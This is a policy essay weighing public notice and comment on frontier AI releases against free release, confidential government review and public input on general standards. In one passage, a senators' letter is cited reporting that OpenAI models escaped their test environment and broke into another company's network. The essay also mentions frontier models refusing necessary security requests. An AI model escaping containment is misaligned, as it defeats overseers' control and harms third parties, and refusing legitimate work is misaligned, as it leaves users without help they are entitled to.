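Knowledge is of little use if the decision-maker can ignore it. When planners prepared the Trans-Alaska Pipeline in the first years of NEPA, Inuit leaders worried about how the huge construction project and influx of workers would affect their way of life. Data & Society's *Measuring Justice* recounts that the impact statement covered the ecological effects but did not fully examine the social ones, and that it became a justification for building the pipeline.

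Supporters of notice and comment argue that a developer that must publish a response to a serious objection has to consider the objection first. A journalist or a court can later compare the response with what happened. An engineer who had raised the same worry inside the company would also have a better chance of being heard. Whether comments change decisions is an empirical question, but the mechanism is plausible.

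Metcalf and colleagues argue that an assessment produces accountability only if the people who wrote it must submit it to someone with the power to demand changes. In human-rights assessments, by contrast, a company typically commissions the study and decides for itself which findings to act on. Defenders of that arrangement reply that the public can punish the company with criticism and boycotts.

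A law requiring developers to collect and answer comments themselves would reproduce the human-rights arrangement. Two state disclosure laws for frontier models don't give regulators the power to halt a deployment either, as an article in Just Security notes.

Written reasons can also be empty. Khan points out that under OpenAI's plan, a developer would write its own safety framework, report on it and decide what to redact, while the yearly audit would only check whether the company had followed the framework. Khan proposes that the law specify what a report must contain, how often it is due and where the company files it. An independent party would rule on disputed redactions, and a regulator would hold a complete confidential copy. Published answers to comments would need similar protections, or a developer could avoid answering its harshest critics by citing a trade secret.

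Publicity has sometimes worked without a formal reply. After reporters revealed the New Orleans policing system, the mayor's office let the contract with Palantir expire. Reisman and colleagues think an assessment would have led to a more rigorous review before deployment, and perhaps a rejection. They may be right, but the case is better evidence for requiring disclosure than for requiring comment.

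### Time to prepare

Advance notice would help people who need to prepare for a new model. A school may need to redesign an exam that the model can pass, and a hospital may have to retrain the staff who check machine-written notes. Volunteers who maintain widely used software may need to fix flaws before a more capable model makes those flaws easier to find.

The June 2026 executive order already reflects this reasoning in giving trusted partners early access to covered models. A public notice would reach everyone else. It would help software maintainers less than early access, since they couldn't use the model to search their own code for flaws, but they could still clear a backlog of repairs and make sure staff are available when the model is deployed.

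This argument depends much more on notice than on comment, since a hospital can retrain its staff whether or not anyone responds to its comments. Comment would add one benefit by letting the hospital report that four weeks is too short.

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a post on the blog AI Futures Notes, argues instead that delay leaves society less prepared. If developers hold models back from the public while continuing to improve them internally, the gap between what companies have and what everyone else has seen grows, and society is less able to understand the technology and react to it. Delay also keeps powerful tools in fewer hands and away from outside safety researchers. This objection is serious because people learn far more about a model by using it than by reading about it.

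Proponents can reply that a notice need not delay a model's release. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* describes the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as spending months in internal use before their public release, while the developer tests them. A 30-day notice could run during those months, and outsiders would know about the new capabilities sooner than they do now. But an early notice would describe an unfinished model, so a hospital might prepare for one that behaves differently by the time it is released.

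### Models already in use inside the company

The same months of internal use create the main difficulty for proponents. A procedure needs a trigger, an event after which the developer must give notice, and public release is the obvious choice because it is easy to see and date. But in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, and see that internal use as a key source of both benefits and risks. Toh (2026) similarly argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, published by the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors as well as public releases.

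A company could avoid a release trigger by keeping its models private. The newsletter Hyperdimensional has discussed Safe Superintelligence, a company that plans to offer no public product until it has built superintelligence. Under a rule tied to release, the public would not hear about any of the company's models until it had built the one that worried people most.

One answer is to require notice earlier. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends that regulators require notice of large training runs, so they would learn of a model before even the company's own staff could use it. That notice would go to the regulator, and the public would have little to comment on at that point beyond the developer's intentions. Lawmakers could therefore require early notice to the regulator, a published summary when substantial internal use begins, and public comment before the first outside customer gets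 access. The public would still have no say over internal use unless the regulator could pause it while people commented.

The procedure could also apply to uses instead of models, as AI Now did when it made an agency's purchase the trigger. A hospital's plan to use a model for triage is specific enough for its patients to comment on. But the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warns that rules based on use can be as onerous as rules based on models, and often more so. If every hospital and school had to hold its own proceeding on the same model, the total work could far exceed a single proceeding for the developer. Use-based rules also would not cover the developer's own researchers unless the law counted research as a use. The Ada Lovelace Institute would have one gate for the model and another for critical or high-risk applications.

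### Updates

Developers often change a model after release. If a company updated its model every month and each update needed 30 days of comment, a comment period would be open 360 days a year. If updates needed no comment, a company could release a modest model, take comments on it, and add contentious abilities later.

Reisman and colleagues' two-year renewal suits a school-assignment system better than a frontier model, which may be obsolete by then. Their provision for a minimal update is more useful because it separates changes that matter from those that don't. Khan's main options for timing transparency reports are to require one for each model, each year or each material change. Notices could follow the same options, but only the last deals directly with updates.

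*The Frontier Act*, a bill in Congress from the Office of Rep. Trahan, takes one step towards defining such changes. It counts the computing power used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other substantial modification" along with the original training, so a model could cross the bill's computing threshold through modifications alone. Computing power is an imperfect guide to risk, though, since a change that uses little of it can remove a safeguard.

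Medical regulation has a tool that would suit comment periods. The FDA lets makers of AI-enabled devices use predetermined change control plans, which describe future modifications. The National Health Council, an American patients' group, says these plans can let AI models change in a controlled way after they reach the market, although it wants additional safeguards. The Ada Lovelace Institute also recommends that developers document planned and foreseeable modifications. For a frontier model, the public could comment once on the plan, and the developer could then make the listed changes without a new proceeding. Any other change would require a new notice.

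A foundation model's abilities can jump unpredictably, so the hard cases would be updates that follow the plan but have surprising results. A plan could set limits on test results, so that a large enough rise in hacking ability, for example, would reopen comment. Khan's analysis suggests that regulators are not ready to set such limits. No agreed methods exist for measuring even cyber capability, and OpenAI's plan would have CAISI develop them with the companies it tests. Until then, the developer would largely decide for itself when a change was big enough to tell the public about.

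## The case for free release and the case for confidential review

Many people who follow AI policy don't want public comment on model releases. Some think developers should release their models freely and fix whatever goes wrong. Others want government experts to review the most capable models in private before release.

### Releasing first and correcting later

The view that inventors should not need permission is usually called "permissionless innovation", which is also the title of a 2014 book by the policy analyst Adam Thierer. Thierer argues that people should be free to experiment with new technologies by default, and that anyone who wants to stop them should have to make a strong case that serious harm will follow. A required comment period would reverse that default, since a developer would have to wait even if nobody objected.

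Much of the argument is about knowledge, and Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes two versions of it. One, from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated economic trade-offs. The other, the Collingridge dilemma, is that people often cannot anticipate a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. On this view, comments filed before release are mostly guesses. A nurse who reads a notice about a new model can only speculate, but after using it for a month could report that it confuses two drugs with similar names.

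Amodei, who runs Anthropic, now wants binding regulation, but he writes that the company found this reasoning persuasive in 2023 and 2024. It feared that laws written too early would create pointless compliance work and miss the most important risks, so it supported disclosure laws instead. Amodei thinks that period ended when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed that frontier models pose real risks to computer security. Supporters of free release could reply that the next danger may be as hard to predict as the last one.

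Supporters of free release can also point out that caution can cause harm. A letter from five senators, published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), describes an incident from July 2026 in which OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and broke into another company's network. The hacked company had to investigate with a Chinese model because an American frontier model refused too many of the necessary requests. But the incident is also awkward for supporters of free release, because the break-in happened during an internal evaluation, when there was no release to correct.

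### Bagley's critique of procedure

A comment period would give opponents of a release a new way to obstruct it. The best-known general account of this problem is *The Procedure Fetish*, by the law professor Nicholas Bagley. Bagley thinks lawyers overstate how much agencies need procedural rules for legitimacy and protection against capture, and that the rules may worsen "the very problems they aim to fix".

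In an adaptation for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, Bagley describes how the rules accumulated. Judges read new duties into the Administrative Procedure Act, Congress passed more statutes, and President Reagan required White House approval for major rules. President Clinton kept that review and signed more procedural laws. Once judges began to enforce NEPA, lawsuits became a regular part of building highways and licensing power plants.

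A comment period for AI could grow in the same way. Suppose a law gives the public 30 days to comment and requires the developer to answer significant comments. A court then finds one answer inadequate, and the next developer spends two months on its answers to make sure a court would accept them. A rival company or a campaign group wouldn't have to win a case to extract concessions, because the prospect of a lawsuit during a launch could be enough.

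Lawmakers could make the comment procedure harder to abuse by barring lawsuits over developers' answers. But without the threat of a lawsuit, developers would likely find it easy to ignore the comments and could reply to everyone with a polite paragraph.

Bagley also doubts that procedure earns public trust. His Niskanen Center essay cites the Federal Reserve, which had a favourability rating of 69% even though it sets interest rates without notice and comment. The public also has high confidence in the armed forces, which are exempt from much administrative law. Bagley concludes that people mostly trust institutions that are capable, prompt and fair.

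This part of the critique applies less well to AI companies. Bagley answers people who call agencies undemocratic by saying that legislatures created the agencies and can abolish them. No legislature created OpenAI or Anthropic, and voters cannot replace the people who run them.

Bagley was writing about government in general and is not against regulation. *The Procedure Fetish*, a Notice & Comment blog post introducing the article, is aimed mainly at "my friends on the left", who Bagley thinks are helping people who want to cripple federal agencies. Bagley wants agencies to have more money and better staff, and would still require them to give reasons for major actions. A reader who accepts this might want Congress to set up a strong AI regulator with few procedural duties, which is much closer to confidential review than to free release.

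### Newcomers and the courts

Paperwork costs a small company proportionally more than a large one. A hypothetical $2 million comment proceeding would consume 0.4% of annual revenue at a company earning $500 million and 40% at one earning $5 million. Established firms might even welcome the expense. Bagley's essay cites research by Brink Lindsey and Steven Teles on how incumbents use government rules, such as occupational licensing, to keep competitors out.

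David Sacks, an investor and adviser to President Trump, raised this objection to a bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress in October 2026. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the draft treats a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Sacks thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". A fixed threshold does catch more companies as computing gets cheaper.

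A second test, based on company size, would answer much of this objection. The framework Anthropic (2026) published in June covers a developer only if it also earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development. A start-up with a dozen employees would be exempt, while a newcomer with a billion-dollar research budget would be covered but could afford lawyers. But small companies that build products on other firms' models would still have to wait for those models.

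Supporters of free release add that someone harmed by an AI product can already sue, and a developer that failed to take reasonable care may have to pay damages. This gives developers a reason to test their models without requiring officials to choose the tests.

Amodei accepts part of this argument. He writes that AI companies should be liable when they fail to exercise reasonable care, and that obeying AI regulations should not protect them, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. But Amodei also wants regulation, and Mowshowitz agrees that lawsuits alone are not enough because the incentives don't match the risks. A company cannot pay out more than it owns, however many people it harms. The victims of a cyberattack may also never find out which model the attackers used, which would leave them nobody to sue but the attackers.

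### Harms that nobody can undo

A developer can correct a release only if it can withdraw the model. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two models. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours, as the senators' letter recounts. It could do this because the models ran on computers that it controlled or could cut off.

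If Anthropic had published the weights, switching off its own service would have done very little, because strangers would already have had copies and some would have trained the safeguards out of them. Theft can have the same result, so Anthropic's framework would require strong security for weights that a company never meant to publish.

This is a good reason to treat open releases differently from closed ones. A developer can respond to most problems with a closed model by blocking certain requests, suspending accounts or withdrawing the model, although a criminal could still use a closed model to do permanent damage in its first week.

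The senators warned that unpredictable American restrictions were increasing the incentive to adopt open-weight models from China. If the United States delayed its own open models for public comment, some users would switch to Chinese models that had not gone through American review. The danger of irreversible harm justifies checking some models before release, but not necessarily by the public.

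### Why review in private

OpenAI argues in its June 2026 blueprint, which Khan analysed, that the federal government should test powerful AI systems because it has resources no company can match, including classified intelligence, secure computers and expertise in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Testers who want to know whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon need to know which facts are secret. Members of the public cannot usefully comment on such a test, and publishing its details might help someone trying to build a weapon.

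Supporters of confidential review consider it compatible with democracy. OpenAI wants decisions about frontier risks made "through representative government, not by private companies acting alone". On this view, people take part by electing the politicians who write the testing law and oversee the testers. That gives them influence over the system as a whole, but no way to object to a particular model.

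### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed in June 2026

OpenAI's blueprint would have Congress adopt the common requirements of state laws such as California's SB 53 and then override state laws on the same frontier risks. Congress would also make CAISI a permanent institution with its own funding. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. CAISI would test a model's capabilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but could not approve or block anything.

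The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and explain its response. This resembles the duty to answer comments, except that the only commenter is a government laboratory. Publication would give journalists and customers something specific to ask about if a company rejected a recommendation. OpenAI also proposes barring federal agencies from using frontier models that have not undergone a recognised safety evaluation, which would give companies a commercial reason to take part.

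Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* quotes the journalist Shakeel Hashim, who noticed that OpenAI's blueprint is unclear about what happens if an evaluation suggests that a model is too dangerous to release. The blueprint calls for "enforceable consequences" when companies break their safety obligations, but leaves the decision to deploy with the developer.

Anthropic's framework relies more on outside evaluators. A covered developer would test its models for four risks: biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. It would publish a summary of the results and a broader risk report at least every six months. An evaluator with no financial interest in the developer would get the unredacted report, access to the developer's most capable models, and answers to reasonable questions. The evaluator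 would then publish a review stating where it disagreed with the developer.

Anthropic also says that there should "ultimately" be a way to block or deter dangerous deployments. It gives lawmakers several options without choosing one. An agency could act if the required documents were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified, biased or given too little time or access, or if the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The remedies include fines, a ban on deploying further models until the company corrects the violation and, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use.

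| | OpenAI's blueprint | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Main examiner | CAISI | An independent evaluator, with a government agency as a possible later substitute |
| What the public sees | CAISI's findings and the developer's response | Test summaries, risk reports and the evaluator's review |
| Who can stop a deployment | Only the developer | An agency or a court, depending on the options that lawmakers choose |
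| If the examiner runs out of time | The developer can release the model without penalty | The agency can treat the evaluation as inadequate and seek a remedy |
| State laws on the same risks | Federal law overrides them | They stay in force unless federal law is at least as strong as the framework's strictest proposals |

The most revealing difference is who bears the burden when CAISI is slow or understaffed. OpenAI's approach would give the public a model that nobody in government had finished testing. Anthropic's approach puts the burden on the developer, which therefore has a reason to give the evaluator early access. A company could reasonably complain that this punishes it for someone else's delay, especially while there are few qualified evaluators.

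The options in Anthropic's framework are weaker than some descriptions of them suggest. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares AI models to aircraft and says that the government should block or reverse the release of any that fail to meet high safety standards. Aviation regulators certify a new design before it carries passengers, but the framework's remedies mostly follow a violation. Its ban applies to "further" models, so a company might release a dangerous model before the agency could act against it. One of the optional safeguards would also stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk, even if government scientists saw a danger that the independent evaluator had missed.

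### Anthropic's later proposals

Under the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October, a judge could prohibit a model's release or use only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). A model that made bioterrorism somewhat easier over several years might never meet that test, because nobody could show that an attack was imminent.

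Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the Frontier Act already before Congress and wrote that it arguably made stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic promised changes after similar criticism from safety advocates.

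At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI that builds better AI, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. Amodei still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful systems first.

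Anthropic has voluntarily begun to follow some of these ideas. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, it has given embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will try waiting 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment (the work of making a model behave as its developers intend).

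These measures cover the months of internal use, which a comment period before public release would miss. An evaluator working inside the company can object while engineers are still deciding how to use a new model. But the public learned of the six-week delay only when Amodei chose to mention it. Outsiders had no chance to argue that six weeks was too short or that the company was worrying about the wrong problem.

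### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

The federal government tried confidential review before it had finished writing the rules. On 24 June 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the administration had asked the company to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of trusted partners first. Altman said the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period" (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*). Stan describes the request as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

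The request came out of conversations with the White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and science policy. Officials were worried about how people might misuse a capable model. OpenAI limited access on 26 June and released the model more widely on 9 July.

The arrangement was in many ways a good safety measure. It was quick, let selected organisations use the model while officials watched for problems, and delayed wider release by only about two weeks. But a hospital or small software company that wasn't selected had no published criteria to consult and no procedure for applying.

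The restrictions on Anthropic's models that month were harsher and no more open. Anthropic responded that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026). Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026) found it hard to identify a coherent strategy behind it.

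### The senators' letter

On 3 August, Senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly wrote to six senior officials about both episodes. They accepted that the administration might have been responding to real dangers. But they complained that nobody could predict what it would do next, so developers might delay their work and customers might avoid building American models into important systems.

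The senators gave the officials 30 days to explain, among other things:

- the public process and standards for deciding that a model is too risky
- the legal authority for each kind of restriction, including export controls on foreign employees inside the United States
- whether independent experts can help develop the tests
- how a company can see the case against it, submit technical evidence and appeal
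- how officials will treat developers with similar models consistently
- how the government records any changes to a model that it demands from a company.

They also asked the administration to work with Congress on a public framework set out in law. They allowed for a classified annex to the reply, so the government could keep some information secret.

The letter asks for a public process, but not for public comment on releases. The right to reply it describes belongs to the affected companies. It mentions customers as people whose access the government should avoid disrupting, and hardly mentions people who never use the models. A system that met every request in the letter would be much fairer to OpenAI and Anthropic, but could still give a patients' group or a teachers' union no way to object to a model.

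### Whether closed review can be captured

Critics of confidential review doubt that it would stay independent of the companies it examines. Officials would depend on developers for access, technical explanations and probably staff. OpenAI's blueprint would bring experienced AI researchers into CAISI for "tours of duty", many of whom would presumably come from the leading companies and hope to return. If no outsiders take part in the review, a company's account of its own model can go unchallenged.

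The companies are also helping to design the system that would regulate them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but questions whether the industry should police itself and notes that Anthropic was then winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. When Amodei first proposed letting the government block models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that the company wanted strict rules to protect its dominance. Hashim made almost the opposite criticism of the October draft, that Anthropic's commercial interests had made the rules too weak. Either way, outsiders have to guess at a company's motives when it negotiates in private.

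Politicians can misuse a closed process too. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* describes how federal agencies moved to stop using Anthropic's models and the General Services Administration announced that it would remove the company from long-term government contracts. When the Commerce Department later restricted two of those models, people asked whether this was retaliation, though Anthropic did not directly accuse the administration of it. Without published standards, outsiders had little basis for judging whether officials would have treated a favoured company the same way.

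Defenders of confidential review reply that opening the process to everyone does not prevent capture. Bagley argues that well-organised groups usually make better use of procedural openings than groups representing the public, so a comment period could increase the industry's influence. Confidential review can also include protections against capture. Anthropic's framework suggests assigning evaluators to companies at random in high-stakes cases, paying evaluators from a common fund, and making them wait before taking certain jobs. It would let lawmakers require the agency to go to court for any penalty and to hold equally capable models to the same standards.

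These protections would help, but most of them depend on publication. An evaluator that has to publish its reasoning risks its reputation if it overlooks an obvious danger, and its critics can compare how it treats different companies. OpenAI's blueprint and Anthropic's framework both require such publication, so neither is fully closed. The review the government set up in the summer of 2026 has no such requirement.

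## The case for public input on general rules instead of each release

A middle position between public comment on every model and private expert review is to let the public help write the standards that all frontier models must meet. Examiners would then check each model against those standards without asking the public again. Many cities regulate building work this way. Residents can comment on the building code, and inspectors then apply it to work such as a new kitchen without holding a hearing.

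The main attraction of seeking comment on general rules is speed. Suppose five companies each released four frontier models a year. A 30-day comment period for each model would require twenty proceedings, many of them overlapping. A single proceeding on a testing standard could cover all twenty models, and developers would know the requirements before they started training.

### Commenting on the standard

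Part of the case appears in an analysis that the Institute for Security and Technology published in June 2026. In it, Khan examines OpenAI's blueprint, which calls for institutions that can update their standards as evidence comes in. Khan observes that such a body is always open to influence from "the most technically capable party before it", which will usually be a leading AI company. Khan argues that changes to binding requirements need notice and comment, but does not compare this with comment on individual releases.

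The blueprint does not mention notice and comment for such changes. Khan thinks the omission would hurt both sides, because public consultation stops revision from "sliding into capture" and a predictable procedure lets companies plan ahead.

A comment period that covered the regulations but not the benchmarks would miss the part that determines which models pass. Benchmarks may look too technical for public comment, but they are the details that most need outside scrutiny. OpenAI wants CAISI to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up the development of AI. As with hacking ability, CAISI would have to develop the method with the developers and rely on measurements they supply. Khan argues that whoever defines the benchmark defines what counts as dangerous, so a neutral law that rests on industry's benchmarks is in effect an industry regime. Khan would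 have CAISI publish its methods, get independent experts to validate them and keep the final say over the text.

The argument from legitimacy is that the standards contain most of the value judgements. Khan notes that the blueprint defines safety as protection from catastrophe, which leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and lost jobs. A tenant rejected by a screening program is as able as any engineer to judge whether a safety standard should cover discrimination, but testing whether a particular model exceeds a limit on hacking ability takes access, equipment and training. Supporters can therefore argue that the public is better placed to comment on standards than on individual releases.

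It is harder to decide how detailed the standards should be. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares broad principles, such as a duty to make frontier systems "safe and secure", with specific rules, such as a duty to follow a named testing protocol. Specific rules are easier to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. The paper recommends starting mainly with principles, watching closely how developers comply, and adding rules as regulators gain expertise.

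That advice is sensible while the science is young, but it weakens the case for consulting the public only on the standards. If the standard requires only that models be safe and secure, the contested decisions come later, when a developer argues that its tests are good enough and a regulator agrees without consulting the public.

### The 2024 consultation on open weights

The US government has already consulted the public on one general question about releases: whether developers should be free to publish the weights of powerful models. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to take public views and write a report. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) then published a request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), which asked about 40 questions and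 gave people five weeks, until 27 March 2024, to answer any of them.

Some of NTIA's questions were factual, such as how long open models take to match closed ones and whether anyone can regain control of weights after publication. Others required judgement, such as whether "widely available" should mean 10,000 recipients or a million, and whether sites such as Hugging Face should host models that fail safety standards. The list suited specialists. A parent worried about fake sexual images of schoolchildren could have answered the question about risks, but would have had to find it among questions on topics such as incompatible software licences.

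NTIA counted 332 written comments, although the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC* gives the number as 362. Researchers at Stanford and Princeton replied, and the software nonprofit Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology drafted a joint letter. Trade associations also commented, including SIIA, which had about 375 member companies (*Response to NTIA's Request for Comment*, 2024). The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank, urged the government not to restrict open models, arguing that restrictions would do little about the risks and would slow innovation. NTIA also held two public events with policy and technology experts.

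NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report*, published on 30 July 2024, found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out permanently. The agency wrote that it had based its findings "in large part" on the comments and its other outreach. But the request for comment contained no draft recommendations, so readers cannot compare the final report with what NTIA planned to say before the comments.

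NTIA's *Recommendations* set out a system of monitoring:

- For each serious risk, the government would choose warning signs, set a threshold for each and list possible responses, including limits on publishing weights.
- It would track how long open models take to catch up with closed ones, because officials would have only that long to act.
- It would decide which open models needed testing before release, and publish the results as far as possible.

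NTIA admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively.

The recommendations had no legal force, so a new administration could ignore them without consulting the commenters again. President Trump revoked the order behind them on 20 January 2025, and the review framework that officials finished in July 2026 reportedly leaves out all open models, including any that NTIA would have wanted to test. If the consultation had produced a binding rule, officials would normally have needed another round of notice and comment to repeal it.

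The consultation also shows how quickly a general definition can become outdated. Biden's order defined the models of concern as having at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. By the time NTIA reported nine months later, Meta had released Llama 3 8B, which was too small to meet that definition but outperformed the much larger Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks.

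### Asking a random sample

Anyone can comment in an open docket, but most people never do. An organiser who wants to hear from the rest can invite a random or representative sample. In a deliberative poll, a method from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, participants answer a survey, discuss specific proposals in small groups and then retake the survey. The lab has run more than 150 of these polls, according to *DeliberationBench* (2026). A citizens' assembly usually meets for longer and writes recommendations.

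Meta used the Stanford method for its 2023 Community Forum on chatbots, in which 393 people in the United States took part. The proposals covered topics such as how human-like chatbots should be and how flexibly they should respond, so participants commented on general behaviour rather than a product about to launch. It was up to Meta whether to act on the results, and it is unclear whether they changed any of its rules or models.

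### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023 Anthropic trained a model on principles the public helped write. It already used a method called Constitutional AI, in which a written list of principles guides a model's training. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 American adults to help write such a list. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and geography, but it was not balanced by race, which the survey company's tools could not track. The researchers also screened out people who had never heard of generative AI.

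Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements, and ideas that a constitution could not put into practice, such as having the AI report crimes.

Software then sorted the voters into two groups with different patterns of opinion. The researchers scored each statement by estimating the share of each group that agreed with it and multiplying the two shares. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would score 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. A statement with 95% support in the larger group and 20% in the smaller would score only 0.19.

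*Alignment as Jurisprudence*, a 2026 legal article, objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The scoring addresses part of that objection, since the larger group could not simply outvote the smaller one. But it protected only the two groups that the software found, so people who shared a concern but were too few to form a group could still be outvoted.

The public constitution shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's own. It put more weight on impartiality and on the needs of people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions and found almost no difference in language and maths ability. The public model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. When someone asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer. The researchers could not directly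 measure how faithfully either model followed its constitution.

Public input changed an experimental model but had much less effect on Anthropic's commercial models, and the company decided each time how much of the public's work to keep. In 2024 it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3. In January 2026 it replaced its list of principles with a long explanation of the values it wants Claude to have. Anthropic's announcement says that the company sought feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models, and does not mention a public panel.

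### OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec

OpenAI tried a different design in 2025. Its Model Spec is a public document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 chatbot requests and explained the rankings, without reading the Spec.

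An AI model then ranked the same responses according to the Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and an AI model separately turned these disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec.

OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. The changes affected the guidelines on political content, according to the AI news site LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). Participants had no chance to check whether the final proposals reflected their views. OpenAI also said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules with higher authority in the Spec. The public therefore had the least influence over the rules that users cannot override, including those meant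 to prevent catastrophes.

This exercise changed a rule, but it is less certain that it changed a model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that training can lag behind the Model Spec. It also says that any employee can propose a change and that staff from across the company approve the final text.

### Larger surveys and AI representatives

Anthropic has since asked many more people much broader questions. It surveyed 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries. In November and December 2025 it also surveyed 51,993 Americans, and it plans to repeat that survey regularly. According to Anthropic, the American survey asked about people's greatest hopes and concerns. The company can learn from the answers what worries people, but they don't give it a specific proposal to accept or reject.

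A newer idea is to let AI agents take part on people's behalf. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment by researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago. In it, 746 people tried three ways of dividing an AI safety budget among four priorities: joining a discussion themselves, sending an agent that had interviewed them, or giving their views to a single AI that decided alone. Most people preferred to speak for themselves, and they liked the single AI least. Using agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. No company rule or model depended on the result.

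Anthis and colleagues suggest that AI agents acting for members of the public could consider private information that companies and governments cannot readily share. Before a model's release, a thousand people's agents might read its confidential test results overnight and report only a verdict. The public could then have a say on a single release with very little delay.

There are good reasons not to rely on this yet. In 5,947 simulated discussions, people got a budget closer to their wishes if they told their agents to write longer messages or be less cooperative. The model behind the agent also made a difference, so someone with a better or pushier agent could have more influence. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested replacing the participants altogether. The researchers built agents from the survey records of people in a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll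 on whether to finish two nuclear reactors. The agents reproduced neither the real panel's starting opinions nor the way those opinions changed.

### Easy agreement on general rules

These experiments suggest that people agree too easily when they are consulted only on general rules. Opinion was lopsided on most statements in the Anthropic exercise. Few people object to an AI that is honest, respectful and helpful. It is harder to decide what the AI should do when those principles conflict, and Huang and colleagues left such conflicts for the model to resolve.

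Anthis and colleagues ran into the same difficulty. They first had AI agents representing invented people draft policies on swarms, which are large groups of AI agents that work together. In 1,000 discussions, the agents always agreed at the earliest opportunity. To get real disagreement, the researchers had them divide a budget instead, so that more money for one priority meant less for another. Invented people may be more agreeable than real ones, but a regulator could easily get the same result by asking the public whether AI should be safe.

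One remedy is to ask the public about specific cases as well as rules. An agency could publish a proposed standard with test results for three hypothetical models and ask which should be allowed on sale. OpenAI's study suggests that ordinary people can do this, since its participants judged specific responses instead of reading a rulebook.

Hypothetical cases still cannot cover everything specific to a real model. OpenAI has had to add rules to its Model Spec for images and audio, autonomous agents and users under 18 as its products gained abilities. NTIA likewise warned that evidence for restricting open models might appear only after developers had built or released models with dangerous capabilities.

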